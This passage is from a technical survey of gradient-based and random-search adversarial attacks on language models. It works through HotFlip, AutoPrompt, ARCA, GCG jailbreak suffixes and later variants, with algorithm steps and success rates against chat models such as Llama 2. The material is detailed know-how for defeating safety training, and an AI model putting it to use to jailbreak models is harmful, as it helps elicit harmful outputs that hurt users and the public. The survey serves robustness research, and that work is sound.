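A greedy search makes whichever single change helps most, then looks for the next. Lei and colleagues identify a condition under which this is provably close to the best the attacker can do. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the attacker's chosen label that they can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that for any set $X$ contained in a larger set $Y$, and any position $i$ outside $Y$,

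$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\geq\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y)$$

If being able to change one more word helps the attacker less when many others can already be changed, a greedy search with a fixed number of changes achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible increase.

Language often violates the condition. Suppose a classifier decides whether a sentence is about food, and the sentence is "She bought a cold cat." Changing only "cold" to "hot" or only "cat" to "dog" doesn't help the attacker, but changing both gives "hot dog". Because the gain appears only after both changes, a greedy search has no basis for choosing the first.

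Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified classifiers, both very different from modern language models. One is a convolutional network, which processes text through a sliding window of a few words. The proof for this one requires that the windows don't overlap, that the final weights are not negative and that the attacker considers only replacements that raise the output of every filter. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit and positive weights, which processes text one word at a time.

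Greedy search can work well without the guarantee. Lei and colleagues tested three methods on a more ordinary convolutional classifier, allowing each to replace up to 20% of the words. The first chose replacements from the gradient alone, using the linear approximation, under which the best word at each position doesn't depend on the others. The second tested replacements on the model one word at a time. The third used the gradient to pick five promising positions and then tested combinations of replacements there. The table shows how often each method changed the classifier's answer.

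| Texts | Gradient alone | One word at a time | Gradient, then testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The classifier's outputs in this test were somewhat random, which probably favoured the third method, because the effect of a single replacement is hard to distinguish from noise. The weak results in the first column are easier to interpret. The linear approximation makes the problem easy to solve, but the solution is usually wrong.

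### No agreed distance

Text has no agreed equivalent of $\varepsilon$, the limit on perturbation size in image attacks. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting "not", a single edit, can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists the proxies researchers use for the similarity of two sentences. Some count changes, such as the share of words replaced or the number of character edits. Others count new grammar errors, score fluency with a language model, or compare neural network embeddings of the two sentences. Human judgments come closest to what researchers mean by similarity, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce.

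These counts can badly misjudge how close two texts are in meaning. One measure on the list, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" score 0.8 out of 1, although they contradict each other. "The film was good" and "I enjoyed this movie" score 0, although they mean nearly the same thing.

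Neural measures have a similar problem. Guo and colleagues used a similarity score from a language model to keep their altered texts close to the originals. In one of their published successes, they attacked a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide limits, and the classifier stopped reporting a contradiction. But the change removes the contradiction, so the new answer is arguably correct.

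The choice of measure affects how robust a model appears. Wang, Bao and colleagues trained a detector to recognize unnatural text and required attacks to keep its score below a limit. Existing attacks then succeeded much less often, and the researchers concluded that the models were more robust than those attacks had suggested. Someone who cares only whether an attacker can cause an error, however odd the text looks, has no reason to adopt this limit.

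For attacks on a chat model's safety training, similarity mostly doesn't matter, because the user can type almost anything and the attacker has no original text to stay close to. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, gives this as the reason why limits on distance are of little use here. Researchers instead limit the attacker's effort, which different papers measure in queries, computation or time. The toolbox records all three, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers to it. Unlike a norm ball, a limit on effort doesn't define a set of inputs on which researchers could show that a model is safe.

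### Text that reads back as different tokens

Even a sequence of real tokens may be impossible to send to a hosted model, which accepts text rather than tokens. An attacker must convert the optimized sequence to text, and the model's tokenizer may split that text into a different sequence.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, describe this with two functions. The encoder $\tau$ turns text into tokens, and the decoder $\kappa$ turns tokens back into text. Encoding a text and decoding the result always returns the same text. The reverse is not true, and a token sequence $\delta$ is called canonical only if it survives the round trip:

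$$\tau(\kappa(\delta)) = \delta$$

GPT-2's tokenizer decodes the tokens "Th" and "ing" to "Thing", but encodes "Thing" as "T" and "hing". This happens because byte-pair encoding, the most common tokenization method, starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority, rather than searching for the longest possible token. Re-encoding can also change the number of tokens. "Th" followed by "inging" becomes "T", "hing" and "ing", which moves everything after it by one position.

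Every text has exactly one canonical token sequence, but the number of other sequences that spell it grows exponentially with its length, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for "Hello, world". Canonical sequences are therefore a tiny share of all token sequences. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves for three common types of tokenizer that adding tokens to the end of a non-canonical sequence never makes it canonical.

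Ordinary text rarely has this problem. When *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) decoded and re-encoded text written by a language model, 99.5% of the tokens matched on average. Guo and colleagues, whose attack favours fluent text, found that about 2% of tokens changed and that the altered texts still fooled the classifier. They calculated all accuracy figures after re-encoding.

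Searches that ignore fluency are affected far more. *AdversariaLLM* examined 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 runs of GCG and found that 56.4% were not canonical. A GCG candidate normally differs from the current suffix by one token, so a single swap often makes the sequence unreachable. At this rate, an attacker would have to draw about 1,170 candidates to get 512 usable ones. Checking them takes little compute because it requires only the tokenizer, not the model.

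The check has to cover the whole conversation. Earlier tools decoded and re-encoded only the suffix, so they missed merges between its first token and the user's question, or between its last token and the formatting that follows. They rejected 54.7% of candidates, about two percentage points fewer than a check of the whole conversation. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older check were unreachable. An attack that relies on such a candidate works when the researcher feeds in tokens directly but fails when a user types the text.

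Correcting this and other errors in how the tools handled tokens, such as misplaced spaces, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The attack algorithm and the models' weights had not changed, so some earlier results had overstated how robust these models were.

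## Ranking token swaps by gradient

An attacker who cannot take small steps can still use the gradient to choose which token swaps to try. The gradient's linear approximation is often wrong over the distance between two tokens, but these errors do little harm if the attacker tests each swap on the model before accepting it.

### The swap formula

Suppose a position in the prompt holds token $u$, and the attacker considers replacing it with token $v$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. *TAO-Attack* explains GCG's ranking with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate between the two embeddings:

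$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_u) + g \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

Subtracting the current loss leaves the swap score, which is the estimated change in loss:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{u \to v} \approx g \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

The score also equals the difference between two slopes with respect to the one-hot vector, $g \cdot e_v - g \cdot e_u$. In the earlier three-word example, replacing "dog" with "sun" scores −3 − (−1) = −2.

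The term $g \cdot e_u$ is the same for every replacement at a position, so the attacker can ignore it when ranking them, but it matters when comparing positions. The predicted improvement from a token with a slope of −3 is large if the current token's slope is 2, and almost zero if it is −2.9.

After one backward pass, the attacker can score all 640,000 swaps in a 20-token suffix by multiplying the gradients by the embedding matrix. With 4,096 entries per embedding, this takes about 5 billion operations, fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process one token.

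### From flipped letters to optimized prompts

Cardoso and colleagues credit this estimate to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that processed news articles one character at a time. Each swap changed one letter. The paper treated an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because either one shifts the later letters of the word by one place.

HotFlip uses a beam search to find changes that work together, keeping a fixed number of the best partial solutions and extending each one. It ranks a series of changes by the sum of their swap scores, recomputing the gradient after each change. For a 200-character text, an alphabet of 70 characters, a beam of 10 and up to 20 changes, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every possible change at each stage would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

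With a beam of 10 and changes limited to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. Attacking by swapping words was harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews and allowed only replacements close in meaning, one or two swaps caused errors on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

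Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short sequence that causes an error on any text it is attached to. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, so a swap's score estimates its average effect. They also added a test that HotFlip lacked. For each position, from left to right, they ran the model on the best-scoring tokens, usually 20 to 100 of them, and kept those with the lowest true loss. Testing more candidates improved the results greatly. Three optimized words placed before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

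Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a gradient step and projecting to the nearest token, and found that ranking by swap score converged faster. The two rules are closely related. For a step size $\alpha$, the squared distance from the end of the gradient step to a token's embedding is

$$\lVert e_v - (e_u - \alpha g) \rVert^2 = 2\alpha \left[\, g \cdot (e_v - e_u) + \frac{\lVert e_v - e_u \rVert^2}{2\alpha} \right] + \alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

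The last term is the same for all tokens, so projection picks the token with the lowest sum of swap score and a penalty for distance. When the step is small, the penalty is so large that projection always returns the current token, and the projected search gets stuck. Ranking by the swap score alone removes the penalty, so the search always has another swap to try, though the new token is often far from the current one, where the estimate is poor.

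*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what language models already know. It adds a few tokens to a fill-in-the-blank question and optimizes them so that the model fills the blank correctly. At each step it works on one position, shortlists the $k$ best-scoring tokens and tests each with a forward pass. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the candidates on another, so a swap that helps only the first batch is less likely to be kept. With such a prompt, RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model, classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

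### ARCA and the averaged gradient

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, changed the estimate itself. HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient at the current token, where it may say little about distant ones. Their algorithm, ARCA, puts $k$ randomly chosen tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ at the position in turn, computes the gradient for each and averages:

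$$\tilde{s}(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v \cdot \nabla_{e_{v_j}} J$$

Here $J$ is the objective that ARCA maximizes. ARCA then tests the best-ranked tokens exactly, as AutoPrompt does. Averaging requires $k$ gradients instead of one, though they can be computed in a single batch.

In the earlier four-token example, the gradient at token A ranks D as the best replacement, although D has the highest loss. The average of the gradients at all four tokens is (0.25, 0.35). This average correctly ranks B first, C second and D last, but it wrongly predicts that all three would raise the loss.

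ARCA can also search for the prompt and the output together, for example to find a French prompt that the model continues in English. Changing an output token affects both how likely the later tokens are and how likely that token itself is given the text before it. The usual gradient captures only the first effect, so for the last output token the gradient of the model's log-probability is exactly zero. ARCA computes the second effect with a forward pass, which gives the exact probability of every possible token at that position, and uses the averaged gradient only for the remaining terms.

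Jones and colleagues tested the algorithms on GPT-2, a 762-million-parameter model, by searching for prompts that the model would complete with the name of a given US senator. ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. Because the output was fixed, the exact term had no effect, and ARCA's advantage came from averaging. The exact term mattered when the algorithms also had to find the output. When they searched for a harmless prompt with an offensive completion, for example, ARCA found examples reliably, while AutoPrompt never found one.

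### Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

GCG shortlists replacement tokens as AutoPrompt does, but considers every suffix position at each step instead of just one. Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 candidates per step, and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each step works as follows.

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current suffix, which gives 640,000 slopes.
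2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Create 512 candidates. For each, pick a position at random and then a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true token-forcing loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The algorithm uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. The best-scoring token and the 256th are equally likely to appear in a candidate, and the algorithm tests at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps. As published, it compares the 512 candidates with each other but not with the current suffix, so the loss rises if they are all worse than that suffix.

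To find one suffix that works for many requests, the attacker limits the length of each request's gradient so that none dominates, then adds the gradients up. The attacker then chooses the candidate with the lowest total loss across the requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The attacker can also add gradients from several models if the models share a tokenizer.

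### Why GCG tests its candidates

In the four-token example, an attacker who trusted the swap scores would choose D and raise the loss. Testing only the two best-scoring tokens, D and B, takes two forward passes and finds B, the token that gives the lowest loss.

These tests also allow the search to work with an inaccurate gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a predicted gradient, which does not need to be exact because the attack still uses the true loss to choose the swap. In GCG's original setting, though, skipping the backward pass would save less than 1% of the computation.

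Nearly all the computation goes into the 256,000 tests, 512 in each of 500 steps. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 9.2 seconds and about 202 trillion operations per step for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, a full run takes about 77 minutes and 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

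### The original comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with GBDA and PEZ, two methods that optimize continuous stand-ins for tokens. Each method optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. The targets were Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2, both with 7 billion parameters. The first test was to make the model output an exact string, repeated for 100 different strings. The second was to find a separate suffix for each of 100 requests the model would normally refuse. The third was to optimize one suffix on 25 requests and then try it on 100 new ones. The table gives the success rates from 2023.

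| Method | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, own suffix | Vicuna, shared suffix | Llama 2, exact string | Llama 2, own suffix | Llama 2, shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GCG outperformed AutoPrompt with the same batch size and no extra evaluations because its candidates cover all positions, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests only swaps there. If that position already holds a good token, AutoPrompt can gain little from the step. The gap was small when the goal was to get Vicuna to comply, but large for exact strings and on Llama 2.

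The comparison with GBDA and PEZ is less even. Each ran 16 sequences in parallel and kept the best, using about 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes. GCG used 16 times as many passes in total. GBDA and PEZ failed in this setup, scoring near zero, but the table does not show how they would have done with as many passes as GCG.

In GCG's results on Llama 2, a suffix shared across requests worked on 84% of new requests, while searching separately for a suffix for each request succeeded on only 56%. The two sets of requests were different but came from the same collection, so working suffixes probably existed for many of the requests on which the separate search failed.

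### Steadier and more accurate gradients

Later variants mostly keep GCG's loop and change one part of it. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, address the instability of the gradient, which can change sharply from one step or request to the next. They replace it with a running average, where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\mu$ sets how much of the old average to keep:

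$$\bar{g} \leftarrow \mu \bar{g} + (1 - \mu) g_t$$

With a separate suffix for each request, the best momentum setting raised the success rate on Vicuna from 75.0% to 76.6%, which is within the variation between runs. With one suffix for many requests, the average rate rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. Momentum helps more in the second case because the algorithm switches between requests, and the running average carries information from one to the next. The baseline worked on one request at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues add up the gradients across requests, so their version might have gained less. All runs lasted only 20 steps, too few to tell whether momentum helps in a full-length search.

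*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to make the gradient more accurate. Each block of a language model adds the result of a calculation to its input, so the gradient flows back by two routes, through the calculation and around it. In most blocks of Llama 2, the contributions from the two routes pointed in conflicting directions. Halving the contribution from the calculation at each block, which requires no extra passes through the model, raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target from 54% to 72%.

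### More than one token per step

GCG changes one token per step, so replacing 20 tokens takes at least 20 steps. *I*-GCG, the method in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), combines the single-token swaps with the lowest true losses into multi-token changes. Swaps that each lower the loss may not lower it when combined, so *I*-GCG also has to test the combinations.

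*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) avoids the extra tests by building candidates that already contain several swaps. It uses the gradient to select promising positions. If it finds $j$ of them, it changes a random $\sqrt{j}$ in each candidate, so 16 promising positions lead to 4 swaps at once. Choosing positions this way also wastes fewer candidates than GCG, which spreads its 512 candidates evenly, about 26 per position, even where the current token is already good.

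### Where the optimized tokens go

The attacker can also choose where in the prompt to put the optimized tokens. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the tokens before the request instead of after it. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the success rate from 45% to 60%. On a Mistral model of the same size, it lowered the rate from 94% to 71%, so neither position is always better.

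They then tried each optimized sequence both before and after the request, and counted a success if either placement worked. For sequences optimized to go before the request, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Part of this gain may come from having two tries. Still, a test that tries the tokens in only one place can miss attacks that would succeed in another.

*SlotGCG* (2026) inserts a probe token into every gap in the prompt, computes a probability for each gap and uses these probabilities to decide where to put the adversarial tokens.

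### Fewer tests on the large model

Probe sampling, the method of Zhao and colleagues, reduces the cost of testing. A much smaller draft model, GPT-2 in their main experiments, computes the loss for all 512 candidates. The target model tests only a small random sample. The algorithm then compares how the two models rank that sample:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i^2}{k(k^2 - 1)}$$

where $k$ is the size of the sample and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are reversed. The target model then tests the draft model's best $(1-\alpha)B/R$ candidates, where $B$ is the batch size and $R$ a fixed reduction factor. With $B = 512$, $R = 8$ and an agreement of 0.5, it tests 32 candidates besides the sample.

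The algorithm measures agreement again at every step, because a draft model may rank the variants of one suffix well and those of another badly. On Llama 2, the time per step fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. The success rate rose from 69% to 81%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the randomness that filtering adds to a greedy search. Too much filtering lowers the success rate, however. In another comparison on the same model, raising $R$ from 8 to 64 reduced it from 85% to 60%.

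Probe sampling's higher success rate may depend on how success is judged, though its time saving does not. Zhao and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When *TAO-Attack* compared the methods on Llama 2 using GPT-4 and human annotators as judges, GCG succeeded in 54% of cases and probe sampling in 56%.

### Escaping a poor suffix

A search that always takes the best candidate can get stuck on a suffix that no single swap improves. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds randomness by drawing replacement tokens with probabilities based on their gradient values, instead of using a fixed shortlist, and by sampling the next suffix instead of always taking the best.

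Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, run many short searches and continue only the promising ones. When a suffix is meant for many requests, its average loss can be low because it works very well on the easy ones, so they give extra weight to the hard ones. They report higher success rates in less time when they add this to several versions of GCG.

### Direction before distance

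*TAO-Attack* (2026) changes how the swap score ranks tokens. The score is a dot product, so it depends on both the direction and the length of the move:

$$g \cdot (e_v - e_u) = -\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert e_v - e_u \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the move and the direction of steepest descent. A long move can therefore outrank a short one that points in a better direction. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 0), and two replacements would move the embedding by (3, 4) and (2, 0). Their scores are −3 and −2, so GCG prefers the first, although it is at an angle of 53° to steepest descent and the second follows it exactly.

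The longer move is also riskier. If the gradient cannot change faster than a constant $M$ per unit of distance, the true change in loss is at most

$$g \cdot (e_v - e_u) + \frac{M}{2}\lVert e_v - e_u \rVert^2$$

With $M = 0.2$, the formula guarantees a drop of at least 0.5 for the first move and 1.6 for the second.

The new rule first shortlists the tokens whose moves make the smallest angle with the direction of steepest descent. It then samples from this shortlist, giving higher probability to tokens with better swap scores, and tests the resulting candidates on the model as GCG does. A smaller angle does not guarantee a lower loss. In the four-token example, the move from A to D is almost exactly in the direction of steepest descent, so this rule would also rank D first, and finding B would still require forward passes.

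In an experiment that changed one component at a time, the attack succeeded on 55% of requests with GCG's ranking and needed 702 steps on average. With the direction-first ranking, it succeeded on 65% and needed 620 steps. Sampling from GCG's scores without the direction rule left the success rate at 55%, so the gain did not come from the sampling. Replacing a modified target text with a new loss that also penalizes refusals helped much more, and the attack then succeeded on every request and needed 261 steps.

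## How well the token gradient predicts the effect of a swap

GCG and its variants assume that a token with a good swap score is more likely than a random token to lower the loss. Wang and colleagues tested this on 20 harmful requests. For each request, they picked four random suffix positions and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position. For Llama 2, this took about 2.6 million forward passes and gave 80 rankings of all 32,000 tokens by their true loss. They then ranked the same tokens by gradient, as GCG does, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

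### Rank-biased overlap

Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares two rankings from the top down. At each depth $d$, it takes the first $d$ items of both lists and computes the share that they have in common. The score is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\text{RBO} = \sum_{d} w_d \, \frac{|R_d \cap G_d|}{d}$$

Here $R_d$ contains the first $d$ tokens ranked by true loss, and $G_d$ contains the first $d$ ranked by gradient. The weights $w_d$ sum to 1 and never increase with depth, so agreement near the top counts most. Identical rankings score 1.

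In the earlier four-token example, the true order is B, C, A, D, and the gradient at A ranks them D, B, C, A. The shares at the four depths are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so with equal weights the score is 0.54. A random order would score 0.625 on average, so the gradient does worse than chance here.

On real models it did slightly better than chance:

| Ranking | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
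|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.50 |

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the score typically exceeds 0.90 for attacks on image models. They prove that GCG's top-ranked token would be the best choice if the loss were linear. The low scores therefore come from errors in the linear approximation.

However, these scores barely measure the top of the ranking, which is the only part GCG uses. Two random orderings of 32,000 tokens share about 1% of their first 320 tokens, so a score weighted towards the top would be close to zero for a random ranking. The reported score for a random ranking is 0.50, which implies that the weights hardly decline over the whole list. GCG shortlists 256 tokens per position, less than 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary. With equal weights, a ranking that put the best 256 tokens in the right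 order and shuffled the rest would score only about 0.535, so a score of 0.506 is compatible with a useful shortlist.

### GCG against random swaps

The same researchers also ran complete attacks, in which the gradient-based method, GCG, did better than greedy random search. Greedy random search fixes a position, tries random tokens there and keeps the best. Both methods attacked the same 200 requests, and a 13-billion-parameter model judged the answers. The table gives the success rates after 500 and 1,000 iterations.

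| Method | Llama 2, 500 | Llama 2, 1,000 | Llama 3, 500 | Llama 3, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy random search | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |

An appendix to the paper gives GCG's final result on Llama 2 as 69.5%, which would make its lead larger. On Mistral and Vicuna, both methods succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 iterations, so those results don't show which method works better.

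### How a weak ranking can still help

A search that tests hundreds of candidate swaps at each step needs only one that lowers the loss. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 random swaps does so. A batch of 512 random candidates then has a 40% chance of containing an improvement. If drawing candidates from the gradient's shortlist doubles the rate to 2 in 1,000, the chance rises to 64%. The search then makes progress at more than half of its steps, even though 99.8% of the shortlisted swaps don't lower the loss.

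The gradient's advantage disappears when improvements are common. If 1 in 20 swaps lowered the loss, both batches would almost certainly contain one. This may be why random search did as well as GCG on Mistral and Vicuna, which are easy to attack.

The gradient can also help by finding larger improvements. In a study of prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, Cardoso and colleagues went back to prompts that GCG had visited and drew new candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients. A token near the top of this ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain because they contained the largest improvements. Since GCG keeps only the best candidate in each batch, a few unusually good ones matter more than the average.

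Cardoso and colleagues also found a systematic error in the gradient ranking. When they drew candidates from the model's next-token predictions instead, many of the tokens that helped had some of the worst gradient ranks. Most were punctuation and formatting tokens, which a gradient shortlist would have excluded.

The gains from better gradient rankings are further evidence that token gradients carry some information. For example, the direction-first ranking in *TAO-Attack* raised the success rate. Using the gradient more carefully should not have helped if it predicted a swap's effect no better than chance.

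### What a gradient costs

Wang and colleagues found that an iteration with the gradient took 85% longer than one with random swaps. In the time GCG needs for 500 iterations, random search can run about 925. It is therefore fairer to compare GCG after 500 iterations with random search after 1,000, although this gives random search slightly more time. On Llama 2, GCG still leads by 53.5% to 37.5%. On Llama 3, random search leads by 47.0% to 44.5%, a difference of only five requests out of 200.

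In GCG's original setting, the backward pass adds less than 1% to the computation, so the 85% overhead probably comes from smaller batches or from details of the software. With large batches, the gradient can be worth computing even if it improves the shortlist only slightly.

### Functional homotopy

Wang and colleagues concluded that token gradients add little and proposed using gradients elsewhere. A homotopy gradually transforms one function into another. An optimizer can use one to turn an easy problem into a hard one in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's solution. An attacker can change the model's weights gradually, unlike the prompt, because weights are continuous.

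The method, functional homotopy, first fine-tunes the model to refuse less, saving copies along the way. The attacker finds a suffix that works on a weakened copy, then starts the search on a copy closer to the original from that suffix. The attacker repeats this step until a suffix works on the original model. Neighbouring copies differ so little that a suffix for one usually needs few changes to work on the next.

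To save time, the researchers did not attack every copy. With 500 copies, they began with the 250th, halfway to the weakest. If the attack succeeded, they moved to the 125th, and if it failed, they went back to the 375th, which was easier to attack.

Searching with random swaps alone, the method succeeded on 99.5% of requests on Llama 2 and 76.5% on Llama 3 after 1,000 iterations. With GCG instead, the rates were 99.0% and 77.5%. The token gradient therefore made little difference when each search started close to a solution.

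The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes and covered all 200 requests, or six seconds per request, whereas 1,000 iterations of the attack took about an hour. The comparison with GCG still favours the new method, because when the attack failed on one copy and the researchers had to return to a weaker one, they did not count the iterations already spent. The 99.5% result therefore took more than 1,000 iterations in some cases, and the researchers did not allow GCG any extra iterations.

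The method uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights instead of the tokens, so, like GCG, it can't be run by a black-box attacker, who has no access to the weights.

The reasoning behind it also has a gap, because a suffix that breaks the original model does not always break the weakened copies. Wang and colleagues tested 50 successful suffixes for each model and found that many of those for Llama 2 and Llama 3 failed on the weakened copies. The set of working suffixes therefore doesn't simply grow as the model weakens, and a search through the copies may miss some suffixes that work on the original.

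### Predicted gradients

GCG can also work with a predicted gradient, because it still tests its candidates on the model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* uses a linear function, fitted to suffixes from real GCG runs, to predict the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass.

Success rates were about the same on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted gradients. On Llama 2, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. Using predicted gradients also produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second wherever the attack succeeded at all. These searches lasted only about ten seconds per request, and the backward pass takes up a much larger share of the time in them than in GCG's original setting.

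In the same paper, gradient accuracy mattered a great deal for attacks that change the embeddings directly and follow the gradient without testing alternatives. On the Qwen2.5 model, ten steps of PGD succeeded on 72.1% of requests with exact gradients but only 18.7% with predicted ones. Errors in the predicted gradients accumulate from step to step because there are no tests to catch them.

This result leaves open whether GCG needs a gradient at all. The paper's random baseline used one random suffix per request, with no search, and succeeded on 8.1% of HarmBench requests on Llama 2. A better test would have kept GCG's loop but drawn the candidates at random. If this version had performed as well as the other two, the predictor would also have been unnecessary.

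The predictor also has to be trained for each model and objective. For one of the embedding attacks, the time saved made up for the training time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts.

### RAILS and search without gradients

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, came much closer to the missing comparison. The core of their method, RAILS, is a random search that tests a batch of random token swaps at each step and keeps the best. They ran this search and GCG with the same loss, a 20-token suffix and 250,000 tests, close to the number in GCG's original setting. On Llama 2, the random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

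This gap is much smaller than the 26 points Wang and colleagues found on the same model. One possible reason is that their random search, as they describe it, worked on one position at a time, a disadvantage AutoPrompt also had against GCG. Some of the 26 points may therefore not be due to the gradient. The two studies also used different requests and measured effort differently, one in iterations and the other in tests.

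The full version of RAILS reached 80% on Llama 2 with two additions. The first is a loss that leaves out later target tokens until the model's most probable output matches the earlier ones. The second is a final check of the suffixes, added because a low token-forcing loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. RAILS records every suffix it tests, then selects 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from different stages of the search, generates full answers to all of them, and uses a classifier to find those that worked.

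Most of the gain came from this selection, since the success rate was still 77% without the new loss. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between the loss and actual success matters more than having gradients. However, GCG did not check 100 answers before choosing, and an attacker could add the same selection step to it. The gradient's value should therefore be judged from the 42% and 45%, while the 80% shows how much success a search can lose by relying on loss alone.

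### Which tasks favour the gradient

The evidence that the token gradient helps is strongest for models that resist attack, when the attacker has the weights and can test many candidates per backward pass. Even then, the evidence is mixed, because GCG, which uses the gradient, had a clear lead on Llama 2 in one study and almost none in the other.

Gradients help least when the target is easy to attack or the attacker has few choices. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found both conditions in attacks on classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. It compared random word replacement with a method that estimated a gradient from the classifier's outputs. When replacements had to stay very close in meaning, the average word had fewer than one allowed replacement, so there was almost nothing to rank. On film reviews, the estimated gradient succeeded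 in 20.4% of cases and repeated random sampling in 17.3%.

Without the limits on meaning, the two methods succeeded in 97.9% and 98.7% of cases, and random sampling needed 16 queries on average instead of 119. But it changed 37.5% of the words, more than twice as many as the gradient method, so an attacker who wants to keep the text close to the original could still prefer the gradient.

The gradient's accuracy may also depend on which part of the model the attacker targets. Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with BEAST, a gradient-free search that extends a prompt with tokens the model itself considers likely. GCG was better at activating features in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly better in the last ones. This may be because a linear approximation gets worse as the signal passes through more layers, although late-layer features also differ in other ways. A hybrid that started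 with a gradient-free search and then mixed gradient-guided and gradient-free swaps did better than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features.

Random search has an advantage when the attacker wants one suffix to work on several models. Unlike GCG, RAILS can be used on models with different tokenizers, because it converts each candidate to text and tests it on every model with that model's own tokenizer. It requires the probabilities of the target tokens, but not the models' weights.

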